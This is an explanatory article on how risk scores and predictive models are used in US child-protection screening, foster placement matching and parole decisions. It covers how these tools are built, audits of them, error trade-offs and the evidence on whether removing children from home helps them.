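# Algorithms in foster-care placement and parole decisions: how they work, what is at stake and who answers for them

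## The two decisions and what depends on them

Child protection agencies and parole boards make decisions about people based on what those people might later do or suffer. A child protection agency investigates suspected abuse and neglect and can, with a judge's approval, take a child from the parents into state care, which is usually called removal. Placement is the choice of whether the child then lives with a relative, with a foster family or in an institution. A parole board decides whether a prisoner may leave prison before the end of the sentence and live under supervision.

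Many agencies and boards now consult a risk score, a number or category that ranks people by the estimated chance of a specific future event, such as a child's removal within two years or a released prisoner's new arrest. Some scores come from a worksheet that staff fill in. Others come automatically from a predictive risk model, a statistical model that researchers fit to past administrative records. How much good or harm a score can do depends on the decision it informs.

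### From a phone call to a new home

A child's case starts with a referral, usually a call to a hotline. US agencies received about 4.365 million referrals in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024, according to *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a review of the annual federal statistics by the blog Child Welfare Monitor. Of the referrals that agencies took up the year before, 70.9% came from professionals, including 21.4% from police and other legal staff and 21.1% from schools, according to the Children's Bureau's federal report, *Child Maltreatment 2023* (2025). State laws require most of these professionals to call.

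The agency then screens the referral, either opening a case (screening it in) or not (screening it out). Agencies screened in 47.1% of referrals in 2024, down from 57.6% in 2017. The people deciding have very little time and work from the caller's account and any files on the family. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, describe the routine in a Colorado county where they ran an experiment. Three or four teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning. In each team, one member looks up old records while another types notes, and the team decides what to do within minutes. About 30% of referrals there lead to an investigation. A family that the team screens out often never learns that anyone called.

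States differ widely in the share of referrals they screen in, or at least in how they count them. In 2023, Alabama recorded 26,397 referrals screened in and 341 screened out, while South Dakota recorded 2,618 screened in and 12,630 screened out.

If the agency decides to investigate, an investigator visits the home and talks to the child, the adults and the person who called. The average time to first contact is 69 hours in the median state, according to the Children's Bureau, though urgent cases often carry a 24-hour limit. Investigators completed 66 cases each over the year. About 37% of American children go through an investigation before adulthood, according to an estimate that Grimon and Mills cite.

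Investigators usually do not confirm the allegation. Agencies found maltreatment for 15.8% of the children whose cases they took up in 2024 and recorded "unsubstantiated" for 56.2%. Most of the other children either went through an "alternative response", which offers the family help without making a finding, or were not the subject of an allegation. An unsubstantiated allegation may still be true, because babies cannot describe what happened and adults lie. Child Welfare Monitor cites research in which a hotline report alone predicted later reports almost as well as a confirmed one.

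Investigators recommend removal for a small share of families. In an emergency the agency can take the child first, but a judge has to review the removal soon afterwards. In fiscal year 2025, 175,008 children entered foster care, according to the Children's Bureau's *AFCARS Dashboard*, the federal count of children in care. Neglect was a recorded reason in 55% of entries, a caretaker's drug use in 29%, physical abuse in 13%, inadequate housing in 10% and sexual abuse in 4%; one child can have several reasons. Removal does not require a confirmed finding of maltreatment. Agencies reported that 105,153 maltreatment victims entered foster care in 2023, along with 40,076 children whom they had not classed as victims. Some of these were presumably siblings of a harmed child, so the second number is not a count of mistaken removals.

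Someone at the agency then has to find the child a place to live. In 2025, 43% of children went first to relatives or family friends, 29% to foster families they had no tie to, and about 15% to group homes, institutions and other residential care.

From there, the court largely controls the case. It can send the child home or permanently end the parents' legal rights, which frees the child for adoption. The federal Adoption and Safe Families Act of 1997 requires states, with exceptions, to seek this termination of parental rights once a child has spent 15 of the last 22 months in care. Of the 169,927 children who left care in fiscal year 2025, 46% returned to their parents, 26% were adopted and 9% grew too old for the system. One in five had spent more than three years in care. At the end of that fiscal year, 46,308 children in care had no legal parent.

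### Whether removal helps

Children who have lived in care die early, use heavy drugs and attempt suicide more often than other children. We can infer almost nothing about the effects of removal from this alone, because these children were worse off before any court order, as Helénsdotter (2024) points out in *Surviving Childhood*, a brief for Swedish policymakers.

The best studies get round this by using differences between investigators. Agencies assign families to investigators more or less by rotation, and some investigators recommend removal much more often than others, so two similar families can get different decisions because they drew different investigators. If researchers compare all the families who drew a strict investigator with all those who drew a lenient one, later differences between the children should come from the extra removals, provided that strict investigators do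 not also differ in some other way that matters to children. The method measures the effect on what economists call the marginal child, whom a strict investigator would remove and a lenient one would leave at home. It gives no information about a child whom every investigator would remove. *Protocol*, the published plan of a systematic review of programmes to prevent placement, credits the economist Joseph Doyle with pioneering the approach and rates such studies as perhaps the closest anyone has come to an unbiased estimate.

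In *Child Protection and Child Outcomes* (2007), Doyle followed children in Illinois and found that those at the margin, especially older ones, tended to do better at home on measures such as delinquency, teenage motherhood and employment. He warned that his estimates were large enough to call for caution. In *Temporary Stays and Persistent Gains* (2022), Gross and Baron applied the same idea to Michigan but found that removal made children safer and improved their schooling. The gains appeared after the children had left care, most of them to return to their parents.

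The grimmest finding comes from Sweden. Helénsdotter (2025) transcribed court documents, linked them to national registers and used differences in how inclined judges were to order removal to estimate its effects. The study found that court-ordered removal greatly increased the risk of death for marginal children, those whose cases could have gone either way. The deaths were mainly suicides and, according to Helénsdotter, occurred while the children were still in care. In a university press release, *Research finds increased risk of suicide and crime after court-ordered child removal* (2024), she cautions against concluding that courts should stop ordering care and adds that voluntary placements might have very different outcomes.

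These results need not contradict each other. Length of stay is one possible explanation, since most of the Michigan stays were short, whereas Illinois kept children in care for much longer in the 1990s, the period Doyle studied. The outcomes also differ, since test scores and repeat abuse show up within a few years, while a criminal record or a job may take a decade. The children whose cases could go either way also differ from place to place. Swedish judges order care for families who have not agreed to it, and these cases are probably harder than an American investigator's typical close call. Nobody has yet shown which of these differences matters most.

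A risk score can predict which children will come to harm, or which ones the agency will remove, without showing whether removal would leave a particular child better off. The evidence does not settle that question even on average for children whose cases could go either way. Grimon and Mills draw the same distinction for the earlier decision to investigate, separating a child's level of risk from the benefit of one more investigation.

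### From the eligibility date to the next hearing

In parole decisions, the state already has custody of the prisoner and must decide whether to give it up. State law and the sentence determine when a prisoner can first be considered for parole. In California, someone who committed the crime before turning 26 generally gets a hearing in the 15th, 20th or 25th year of imprisonment, depending on the sentence. A prisoner of 50 who has served 20 years can qualify under a separate rule for the elderly. The California Board of Parole Hearings' *2025 Report of Significant Events* (2026) describes these rules and their exclusions.

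*Parole in Perspective* (Wang, 2025) is the widest recent survey of how parole boards decide. Wang wrote it for the Prison Policy Initiative, a research group that campaigns against mass incarceration. It covers 35 states with discretionary parole, where a board may grant or refuse release. The board reads a file on the crime, the criminal record, conduct in prison, completed programmes and plans for life outside, and in most of these states it also sees a risk score. Usually the prisoner gets a hearing or an interview, but Georgia's board decides from the file alone, and Michigan's can release someone without an interview if the file makes a grant look very likely. Wang suspects that understaffed boards with growing caseloads rush, and that rushed decisions tend to be denials.

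In 24 of the 35 states, the test is "a reasonable probability" that the applicant will obey the law, or something similar. All 35 require the board to weigh the seriousness of the crime, the criminal history or both, which the prisoner cannot change. Only about half of the statutes mention conduct and achievements in prison.

Parole grant rates vary widely between states, even under these broadly similar rules. Wyoming grants parole to 76% of applicants and South Carolina to 4%, while ten states grant it to half or more. States count hearings in different ways, so small gaps mean little, but counting rules cannot plausibly explain the gap between Wyoming and South Carolina. In the states with figures for 2024, 113,553 people had a hearing and did not get parole. Across 25 states, the number of hearings fell from about 270,000 in 2019 to 201,000 in 2024.

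In California, for example, a psychologist rates the prisoner's risk of future violence as low, moderate or high before a parole hearing, using a structured guide and professional judgement. The rating may be up to three years old at the time of the hearing. The governor appoints the parole board's commissioners. In 2025 the board reached a decision in 3,458 hearings and granted parole in 24% of them, down from 31% the year before. The grant rate was 53% for prisoners rated low, 25% for those rated moderate and 1% for those rated high. Another 2,181 prisoners waived their hearings.

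A grant of parole comes with conditions. Some boards require the prisoner to finish a particular programme before release, which can have a long waiting list or not be offered at that prison. In California, parole lasts two years for most people with fixed sentences and three for those with life sentences.

How long a prisoner waits for another hearing after a denial depends on the state. Wang lists five states, including Colorado and Hawaii, that must hold one at least once a year. Georgia can wait up to eight years and California up to 15. Of the 35 states, 15 publish individual parole decisions online, and only four of those publish any reasons.

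### Which mistakes anyone notices

If a parole board releases a man and he kills someone, there is a victim, a news story and a recorded vote for reporters to look up. If the board refuses a man who would have lived quietly for the rest of his life, nothing reveals the mistake. He stays in his cell, and his good behaviour there looks like proof that prison works.

Between mid-2011 and mid-2020, 6,220 people with life sentences left California prisons after the state's parole board granted them parole. Within three years, 166 of them (2.7%) had a new conviction of any kind, and 30 (0.5%) had one for a felony against a person. But the board also turned down 2,626 people in 2025 alone, and nobody can say how many of them would have avoided a new conviction if released. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, because the outcome is known only for people who received one of the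 two possible decisions. A board could have a low reconviction rate because it chooses well or because it refuses many people who would not have reoffended.

Wrongful denials occasionally come to light. In 2025 the California Board of Parole Hearings learned that some prisoners' positive drug tests for opiates might be false. Its lawyers started with 461 hearings at which people on addiction medication had been denied parole, narrowed these to 99 people with a positive test in the suspect months, and read the transcripts. Thirteen people were referred for new hearings. The board began this review because of the suspected testing error and did not look for other errors.

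In child protection, the visible error is a death. The federal estimate for 2023 is that 2,000 children died from abuse or neglect. *The Nation's Children* (2026), a fact sheet from the Child Welfare League of America, reports that deaths fell from 1,979 to 1,773 the following year, but Child Welfare Monitor traces the whole decline to five states that had changed how they counted deaths or had counted them badly, so even deaths are counted inconsistently. There is no count of needless removals. The closest federal figure is the 7,040 children who left care in 2025 after fewer than eight days, which is a poor measure because some real emergencies end within a week.

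Parole grant rates were lower in 21 states' latest figures than in 2019 and higher in seven, which roughly fits the expectation that this kind of pressure pushes officials towards refusal. The same pressure might be expected to lead to more child removals, but child protection agencies have recently been opening cases on a shrinking share of referrals. Child Welfare Monitor, which dislikes the trend, blames a belief among legislators and agency heads that intervention does more harm than good. Missed harm can also stay hidden when no child dies. Grimon and Mills calculate from California records that most children with a first confirmed finding of maltreatment had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated.

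### Counting the errors

This example, with invented numbers, introduces the terms needed to compare the two kinds of mistake. A tool scores 1,000 people and flags everyone above a cutoff, the score above which people are treated differently.

| | Event happens | Event does not happen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

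The base rate is the share of the whole group to whom the event happens, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. The 140 flagged people to whom it does not happen are false positives, and the 40 unflagged people to whom it does are false negatives. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people to whom the event happens, here 60 in 200, or 30%.

Calibration means that predicted rates agree with observed ones. If the tool gave each of the 200 flagged people a 30% chance and each of the other 800 a 5% chance, it would be perfectly calibrated, because the predicted outcome occurs for 60 of the 200 and 40 of the 800. But it would not occur for seven out of ten flagged people. People who call a tool "accurate" may mean any of these numbers, so the word is unclear unless they specify which one.

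Positive predictive value is much lower when the event is rare. If the tool is as accurate as before, it flags 60% of the people to whom the event happens and 15.6% of the others (140 of 900). About 5 in 1,000 of California's released lifers commit a felony against a person. Among 1,000 of them, the tool would flag 3 of those 5 and about 155 of the others, which gives a positive predictive value of about 2%. The prisoners whom the board refused to release may well have a higher base rate, but nobody knows, for the reason above. A higher cutoff would reduce false positives but add false negatives.

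"The event" in such a table is whatever somebody recorded, usually a removal, an arrest or a conviction. The recorded event is a proxy outcome, meaning that it stands in for the harm the agency cares about, and one can occur without the other.

### What the rules let a score do

Those 200 flags can have different consequences for the people who get them. In the mildest arrangement, the score is advisory. Screening teams in Grimon and Mills's Colorado county could choose whether to look at a score from 1 to 20 for a child's risk of removal within two years. They looked in at least 73% of decisions and remained free to disagree with it. (The tool resembles the older Allegheny Family Screening Tool, or AFST, which Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used since 2016.) Parole boards also depart from their guidelines. Wang found that in every month with data, boards in Alabama and West Virginia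 granted parole far less often than their own guidelines recommended.

A score can also trigger a default. In Hawaii, the board must grant parole to a prisoner rated low-risk unless certain exceptions apply or it can show good cause to refuse. The board can still depart from the score, which is called an override, but it has to give the reason. Hawaii's default favours the prisoner, but a county could just as easily adopt one that sends an investigator to every family scoring above a cutoff.

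A score can also bar a person from consideration altogether, under a rule called an eligibility gate. Louisiana has one for parole, based on a reoffending score called TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry). Anyone the gate excludes never reaches the people who might have disagreed with the score. With the numbers in the table, a gate would turn away 140 people to whom the event was not going to happen, and no board would hear their cases and have a chance to discover the errors.

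## Predicting which children will be removed from home

The AFST comes from Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, and several newer hotline tools follow its design. The score applies only to calls the county is free to dismiss. Pennsylvania law requires an investigation when a caller alleges abuse or severe neglect, so the AFST mostly concerns milder neglect. Before 2016 the county's screeners had no risk tool. They could look up the people named in a call and had to review the relevant records, but they faced more than 80 decisions a day and could not get through all the files, according to a research review by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024).

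The AFST condenses those files into a number. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) explain in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* how they built its second version, which came into use at the end of 2018. The county has since moved to a third version with much the same structure.

### From county records to a score

The county's data warehouse links records about everyone on a referral: the child, other children, the parents and the alleged perpetrator. The second version drew on child protection files, the county jail, juvenile probation, public mental health and addiction services, and birth records. The first version also used welfare and food aid records, but the developers dropped them because the data had changed over time.

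To fit the model, the developers started with 82,211 records from April 2010 to July 2014, each describing one child on one referral. They kept the 45,801 records of referrals that the county had investigated, and they noted whether each child went into care within two years. The model was therefore trained only on families that screeners had chosen to investigate, but it now also scores the kind of families they chose not to investigate.

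Each record had 451 candidate variables. These included the number of reports about the child in the past 90 days, the months a parent had spent in the county jail over three years, the mother's age at the birth, whether she had smoked before the pregnancy, and the local poverty rate. The developers fitted the model on 70% of the records and tested it on the rest, keeping children from the same referral together. In the first version, some siblings had been divided between the two sets, which made the model look more accurate than it was.

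The underlying method is logistic regression, which adds up weighted variables and converts the total into a probability:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₄₅₁x₄₅₁

Here p is the estimated chance of removal, each x is the value of a variable and each β is its weight. The odds of removal are p / (1 − p). If a variable has a weight of 0.7, each one-unit increase in it roughly doubles the odds. A variable with a weight of zero has no effect on the score.

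Ordinary logistic regression chooses the weights that best fit the past cases. With hundreds of overlapping variables, it also fits accidents of the data that will not recur. The developers used a version called LASSO, which chooses the weights that make the following quantity as small as possible:

−(1/n) Σᵢ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ] + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

In this expression, n is the number of records, and y is 1 for a child who went into care and 0 for one who did not. The first part is large when the model gave a low probability to what happened. The second part is the penalty, which grows with the size of each weight, positive or negative. A variable keeps a weight only if it improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty, so many weights shrink to exactly zero. A larger λ increases the penalty and leaves fewer variables in the model. In the AFST, 126 of the 451 variables kept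 nonzero weights. The others may still be related to removal, because when two variables carry nearly the same information, LASSO often keeps one and drops the other.

The developers set λ by repeatedly fitting the model on nine tenths of the training records and checking it on the remaining tenth. They judged performance by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen child who went into care scores higher than a randomly chosen child who did not. Random scores would give 0.5. LASSO reached 0.76 on the test records, compared with 0.64 for ordinary logistic regression. Two methods that combine hundreds of decision trees also reached 0.76, but the developers preferred LASSO partly because a list of weights is easier to install and debug.

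The last step converts probabilities into ranks. The developers sorted the estimated probabilities in the test records into twenty equal groups, so a score of 20 means that a child's estimate is as high as those in the top 5%. About 55% of the children who scored 20 went into care within two years.

The chance of removal rises very unevenly with the score. In the related Colorado tool, it is under 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. That tool also shows the percentage in a corner of the screen, but Grimon and Mills found that the teams seem to have discussed only the score. A screener who hears "15 out of 20" could easily think the chance is much higher than 14%.

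The Colorado model was trained on about 500,000 records from across the state, and most of its predictive power comes from the family's past contact with child protection. It does not use the current allegation, because the text of new calls never reaches the state's servers. The first version of the AFST also left out the allegation, but the second includes its category, such as neglect or truancy, partly because screeners had found the scores hard to believe without it.

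### One invented family

Suppose a school nurse calls about a seven-year-old boy who comes to class hungry and says there is no heating at home. He lives with his mother and his eight-month-old sister. The county received two earlier reports about him in the past 18 months, and one also named the baby. The mother, whom the nurse's report lists as the alleged perpetrator, spent two months in the county jail within the past three years and has used a public mental health service. Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, paid for both births.

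The AFST has used all of the variables below, but the weights and the score boundaries are invented.

| | Boy, 7 years | Baby, 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Under one year old (+1.2) | 0 | +1.2 |
| Reports in past 18 months (+0.2 each) | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Inadequate home alleged for this child (+0.3) | +0.3 | 0 |
| Parent's months in jail, past three years (+0.1 each) | +0.2 | +0.2 |
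| Alleged perpetrator used mental health service (+0.3) | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Medicaid paid for the birth (+0.3) | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Total | −1.5 | −0.8 |
| Estimated chance of removal | 18% | 31% |
| Score | 14 | 18 |

The screener sees one result for the whole family, based on the child with the highest score. The nurse called about the boy, but the result comes from the baby's score of 18. With a score that high and a young child in the home, the county's current rules replace the number with a "high-risk" label and make investigation the default.

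Without the mother's two months in jail, the baby's total falls to −1.0 and her estimated chance of removal to 27%. If a score of 18 begins at 29%, her score drops to 17, which has no default attached. The model would count those two months even if a court had later dismissed the charge. It would also give the same score whether the heating had been off for one night or all winter, so the screener still has to find out from the nurse how long it was off.

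### Why removal stands in for harm

No agency has a reliable record of which children suffer abuse or neglect, and deaths are too rare to train a model on. Agencies do record whether each child was removed from home. Removal also requires a judge's approval, and Grimon and Mills describe it as one of the more reliable signs of severe concern in an agency's own files.

The first AFST used two models. One predicted removal, the other predicted whether someone would report the child again after the county had dismissed a call, and the screener saw the higher score. Vaithianathan and colleagues dropped the second model because parents fighting over custody can generate repeated calls when the child is in no serious danger. New reports were also the most racially skewed step in the process, and the second model's score added nothing to the removal score when the developers compared both with hospital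 injuries.

The county's public description has moved away from this definition. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", but in the county's published accounts of the model, the predicted event is removal. A family can score high because the home is dangerous, or because caseworkers tend to remove children from families with its kind of record, and the model cannot distinguish between the two. Richard Wexler, who runs a group that campaigns against needless removals, calls such predictions self-fulfilling in Defector, a news site sharply critical of child-welfare agencies. He argues that if a caseworker mistakes poverty for neglect this year and the family is still poor next year, another caseworker may well repeat the mistake, making the model's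 prediction look correct.

The score can also help bring about the removal it predicts, since a high score makes an investigation more likely and an investigator may find grounds for removal. The county limits this by hiding the score from investigators. The problem did not affect the second version's training data, because the outcome records end in July 2016, a month before the AFST went live. A model fitted to later records would learn partly from decisions that the AFST had influenced. Good casework, by contrast, makes the score look less accurate, because the prediction counts as a false positive if the county helps a high-scoring family and the child stays safely at home.

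The developers tested how well the score reflects harm by linking it to records from the children's hospital that most local families use. Children in the high-risk group had 1.73 times the odds of a hospital visit for injury and 1.46 times the odds of one for an abusive injury. As a check, the developers looked at cancer, which neglect should not cause. The odds for cancer were 1.23 times as high, with a margin of error that included no difference. The developers concluded that high scores were linked only to abuse-related injuries.

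That conclusion is too strong. The margin of error for cancer ran up to 1.61, so it also included an effect as large as the one for abusive injury. Among children who were not Black, the high-risk group had 1.68 times the odds of a cancer visit, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. High scores may partly identify families whose children are ill or use this hospital more. Grimon and Mills's Colorado trial provides better evidence. In its control group, where the teams could not see the scores, children with higher scores later had more of the hospital visits that doctors associate with maltreatment. The score seems to help predict harm, though probably less well than it predicts removal.

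A prediction of this kind can lead to an offer of help instead of an investigation. *AI Mismatches* (2025) describes a related model that Allegheny County runs for Hello Baby, a programme that offers families early help at three levels. A family that the model wrongly scores high is offered support it may not need.

### The choices inside the model

In 2023 Gerchick and colleagues published *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit of the AFST for the American Civil Liberties Union. They used the county's training data, the weights of an updated second version of the model, and three months of scores from live use. The audit treats the model's technical settings as policy decisions that nobody debated as policy. The developers had called one threshold for selecting variables "rather arbitrary" in a footnote to their first report.

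The auditors first criticize the rule that gives a family the score of its highest-scoring child. The tool is designed to give about 5% of children a score of 20, but under this rule far more than 5% of households score near the top, partly because larger families have more chances to include a high scorer. Under the county's rules, the tool would have labelled 33% of households with a Black member high-risk, compared with 20% of other households, and family size did not explain the gap. The developers had mostly reported accuracy for individual children. When the auditors measured it for households, the unit screeners see, they sometimes found a lower AUC and more false positives.

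Critics also object to the county's stated wish to use as much information as possible, because public databases record the use of public services but not a parent's visits to a private therapist. The auditors found people whose records differed only in whether the alleged perpetrator had used public mental health or addiction services. Those whose records showed such use scored up to three points higher.

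Some variables can never improve, such as whether a parent has ever been in the county jail or anyone in the household has ever been on juvenile probation. When the auditors retrained the model without these "ever-in" variables, the AUC fell from 0.739 to 0.737. Removing all juvenile probation data had the same tiny effect on the AUC, but it cut by more than 10% the share of families with a probation record whom the tool labelled high-risk.

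I don't think the tiny change in AUC proves that these variables are useless. The AUC compares pairs of children across the whole range of scores, including many far from the cutoff, so it can barely change even when different children are flagged. But this also supports the auditors' main point, because the developers used the AUC to choose their model, and it was nearly the same for versions that flag different families. The choice between those versions has to be made on some other basis, and the county's residents could reasonably expect a say in whether an old jail stay should count against a parent.

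The auditors asked the county for comment twice in early 2023 and had received none when they published. In its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services had agreed with two outside ethicists that declining to use a more accurate tool would raise serious ethical problems of its own. Even before the household score existed, county policy required staff to assess every child on a referral, whichever one the caller was worried about. The auditors accept this, but point out that the screen could have shown each child's score separately.

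In its 2024 review, the county argues that anyone judging such models has to consider the methods they replace. Before the AFST, its screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones. The county is right to ask for this comparison, but the figures appear to use the model's own scores to define risk. If so, they show that screeners disagreed with the model, and outside evidence, such as hospital records, is needed to show which was right. The county also cites research in which gaps between Black and white children narrowed after the tool was introduced. Two of the tool's developers and a third researcher study racial disparities further in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026).

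### New York's model of severe harm

New York City predicts severe harm to children instead of their removal from home. Its Administration for Children's Services has used a predictive score since 2018 to find children at high risk of such harm, and it now runs six algorithms. According to Defector's summary of a 2025 investigation by the news outlet The Markup, the original model uses 279 variables and was trained on cases from 2013 and 2014 that ended with a child severely harmed. The agency says that the algorithms rank cases for staff to review and do not make final decisions.

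Severe harm is closer to what an agency wants to prevent than removal is, and a model trained to predict it is less likely to reproduce caseworkers' habits of removal. But severe harm is rare, so the model has fewer cases to learn from, and most of the families it flags will probably never seriously harm a child. The data also include only the harm that the agency discovers, and it is more likely to discover harm in families it already watches.

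The inputs reintroduce many of the problems that the choice of outcome avoids. They include the mother's age, the neighbourhood, whether a parent suffered abuse as a child, and earlier contact with the agency, even where it found nothing. Others, such as the family's "financial resource management" and whether a parent is "unable/unwilling" to provide food, clothing and shelter, look like a caseworker's written judgements, so a model that uses them would still depend on somebody's opinion of the home. The "unable/unwilling" category also groups parents who cannot afford these things with parents who will not provide them. The agency's own technical audit found "substantial variation across race/ethnic groups", which the agency attributed partly to real differences between groups and partly to bias. The city's yearly disclosures omit details of the training data and of how caseworkers use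 the results.

### Reading the caseworker's notes

All of these models use database fields, but much of what caseworkers know about a family is in their written notes, which language models can read. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to do this with a child protection agency in a large Canadian city, two of whose staff were co-authors. The agency worried that some families stayed under its supervision longer than necessary, and it wanted to know why rather than get another prediction of removal.

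In the first month of a long-term case there, the caseworker and family draw up a service plan. One objective might be for a child to grow up with parents who settle conflicts calmly, and a step towards it might be for the father to learn to control his anger. The researchers first ran BERTopic, a program that groups texts by theme, on the plans and on the routine notes that followed. They then had Llama 3.1, an open language model, pick out the notes about a family's goals, and compared its choices with labels they had assigned by hand. They ran the model on local machines because the notes were too sensitive to send to an outside company.

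The tools could help show whether a case was moving forward or had drifted from its plan. They missed developments that only a trained social worker's judgement would pick up, which were the ones staff most wanted help with. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024 and newer models are much stronger, so the result is weak evidence about what language models can do now. But a stronger model would still have only what the caseworker chose to write down, and Moon and colleagues cite their own earlier work on the limits of predicting outcomes from such notes.

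Software that tracks parents' progress could prompt a worker to close a case when the parents have done everything the plan required. A risk score built from their past would barely change in response to that progress.

### The checklists these models would replace

Most American agencies already use a risk tool, usually a worksheet. About two thirds of states have a version of the one from Structured Decision Making (SDM), in which a worker answers a short list of questions and the answers add up to a risk category. The county's review lists the weaknesses of such worksheets: they have to be short, some of the questions are subjective, workers fill them in wrongly, and hardly anyone has checked them against local outcomes.

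Researchers in California compared SDM with a model patterned on the AFST. They looked at the 7% of children the model ranked highest and an equal-sized group that SDM rated very high-risk. In the model's group, 74.9% went into foster care, compared with 50.3% in SDM's. Children in the model's group were also more likely to have three further referrals (29.5% against 12.7%) and to have a confirmed allegation (33.0% against 12.8%).

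Emily Putnam-Hornstein, one of the AFST's developers, led that comparison, and counting foster care placements favours a model built like the AFST. The other two measures make it harder to dismiss the result on those grounds, although they too are events inside the child protection system. I think the automated model ranks families better by their future involvement in that system. The comparison does not show which tool is better at finding children in danger whom nobody has reported before, and a model that relies on past records is likely to be weak at this.

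One advantage of a worksheet is that a parent's lawyer can read it and dispute an answer. The AFST is more open than many models, since the county publishes the variables and provides the weights on request. In Colorado, however, the developers and the county agreed not to disclose which variables the model kept. Automation also does not end all tampering and error. A worker can skew the answers on a worksheet to get the category she wants, but an error in a linked jail record affects an automated score without anyone in the room noticing.

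### Adoption in 2026

Estimates of how many agencies use predictive models depend on what counts as one. A 2021 survey cited in the ACLU audit found predictive tools of some kind in at least 11 states. StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* covers a federal meeting of 21 state and local agencies in December 2025. Only four of the states represented had counties using predictive risk models: California, Colorado, Oregon and Pennsylvania. Oregon may not belong on that list, since Grimon and Mills cite a 2022 news report that it was dropping its tool. Many agencies hold back because they do not trust their own data. Erin Dalton, who directs Allegheny County's human services, thinks that linking records between agencies matters more than how clean the records are.

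The federal government now openly promotes the technology. In March 2026 the Administration for Children and Families, which funds state child protection, published an issue brief called *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools*. The brief recommends predictive models for hotline screening and for supervising open investigations, and suggests further uses from staffing to matching children with caregivers. It also describes the manual tools as having "minimal predictive accuracy", which is hard to reconcile with California, where half of the children in SDM's highest group went into care.

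In the summer, the Administration for Children and Families offered $6 million in about ten awards of $400,000 to $600,000, with applications due by 13 July (*Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants*, 2026). It has since chosen ten jurisdictions (*ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions*). If it spent the full amount, each received the maximum. States need not wait for another round of grants, because according to StateScoop the federal government will also pay half of certain costs, with no overall limit.

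The Administration for Children and Families' *ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics* argues for the grants partly on the grounds that identifying low-risk families will reduce unnecessary entries into foster care. This depends on agencies acting on low scores as readily as on high ones. When the county introduced the second version of the AFST, its rule for high scores covered 24% of referrals and its rule for low scores covered 4%. The county has since widened the low-score rule.

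Idaho planned to start a pilot in January 2026 and extend it statewide in March. Its software would give workers risk scores when a report comes in, show supervisors the scores and histories of open cases, and map family relationships. Oklahoma, one of the ten grant winners, was awarded $600,000 over three years for a pilot due to begin on 30 September, according to Tulsa Today's *OKDHS Secures $600K Federal Grant* (2026). State officials promise that the model will help staff spot patterns earlier and will never replace their judgement. In their announcement, they do not say what event the model will predict.

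## Matching children with foster homes

When a caseworker removes a child from home, the child often needs a place to sleep that same night. Many children go to relatives, which leaves little matching to do, since the agency just checks the relative's home and decides whether to approve it. For the others, someone has to find a foster family that has room and will take that particular child.

Usually a worker phones licensed homes on a list, one by one, until one agrees to take the child. *How to Use Prices for Efficient Online Matching* (Highsmith, 2026) describes a faster version used by a national American nonprofit that finds temporary emergency homes for state agencies. When a child needs a placement, the nonprofit texts every host home, and the first to reply can take the child.

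This routine is quick and doesn't require anyone to score families, and people who volunteer for a child may be more committed than people an agency chooses. But the family that answers first may be the only one that could have taken the next child. Highsmith points out that this can happen even if every host family wants what the nonprofit wants, because the families cannot coordinate. A couple who could manage a difficult teenager cannot know that one will need a home in a few days.

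### Three children and three homes

In this invented example, Maya, 4, needs a home on Monday, Leo, 8, on Tuesday, and Sam, 15, on Wednesday. Three families can each take one child, but the Coles only take children under 12. The numbers are the estimated chances that a placement would last a year.

| | The Averys | The Brooks | The Coles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya, 4 | 80% | 75% | 60% |
| Leo, 8 | 70% | 40% | 50% |
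| Sam, 15 | 60% | 30% | will not take him |

Suppose the worker gives each child in turn the best home still free. Maya goes to the Averys (80%), Leo to the Coles (50%) and Sam to the Brooks (30%). On average, 1.6 of the three placements last. If the worker could decide all three placements at once, she would send Maya to the Brooks (75%), Leo to the Coles (50%) and Sam to the Averys (60%), and an average of 1.85 would last. Maya's chance of a lasting placement would fall by five percentage points, while Sam's would rise by thirty.

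Phoning round can be worse than either. If the Averys answer first on Monday and the Brooks on Tuesday, Sam has nowhere to go on Wednesday, although the Coles still have an empty room.

Written as an optimisation problem, the task is to choose the values of x that make this total as large as possible:

Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

Here qᵢⱼ is the predicted quality of placing child i in home j, and xᵢⱼ is 1 if the child goes there and 0 otherwise. Each child can go to only one home, so the x values for a child add up to at most 1, and the x values for a home add up to at most the number of places it has. If a family refuses a child, or its licence does not cover a child of that age, the x for that pair must be 0. Computers solve problems of this form exactly and quickly, even with thousands of children. The difficulties are estimating q and not knowing which children will need a home tomorrow.

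Maximising the total is also debatable. Maya's lawyer could object that Maya got her second-best home for the sake of a boy who had not yet come into care. An agency might prefer to maximise the worst-off child's chances instead. Both aims lead to the same assignment in this example, but they can conflict, and an agency that buys matching software has chosen between them even if no one discussed it.

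### Placing now or holding a home back

On Monday the worker knows only about Maya. She could wait until Wednesday and place all three children together, but Maya would spend two nights in an office or a shelter. Or she could send Maya to the Brooks straight away and keep the Averys' place free in case a teenager needs it.

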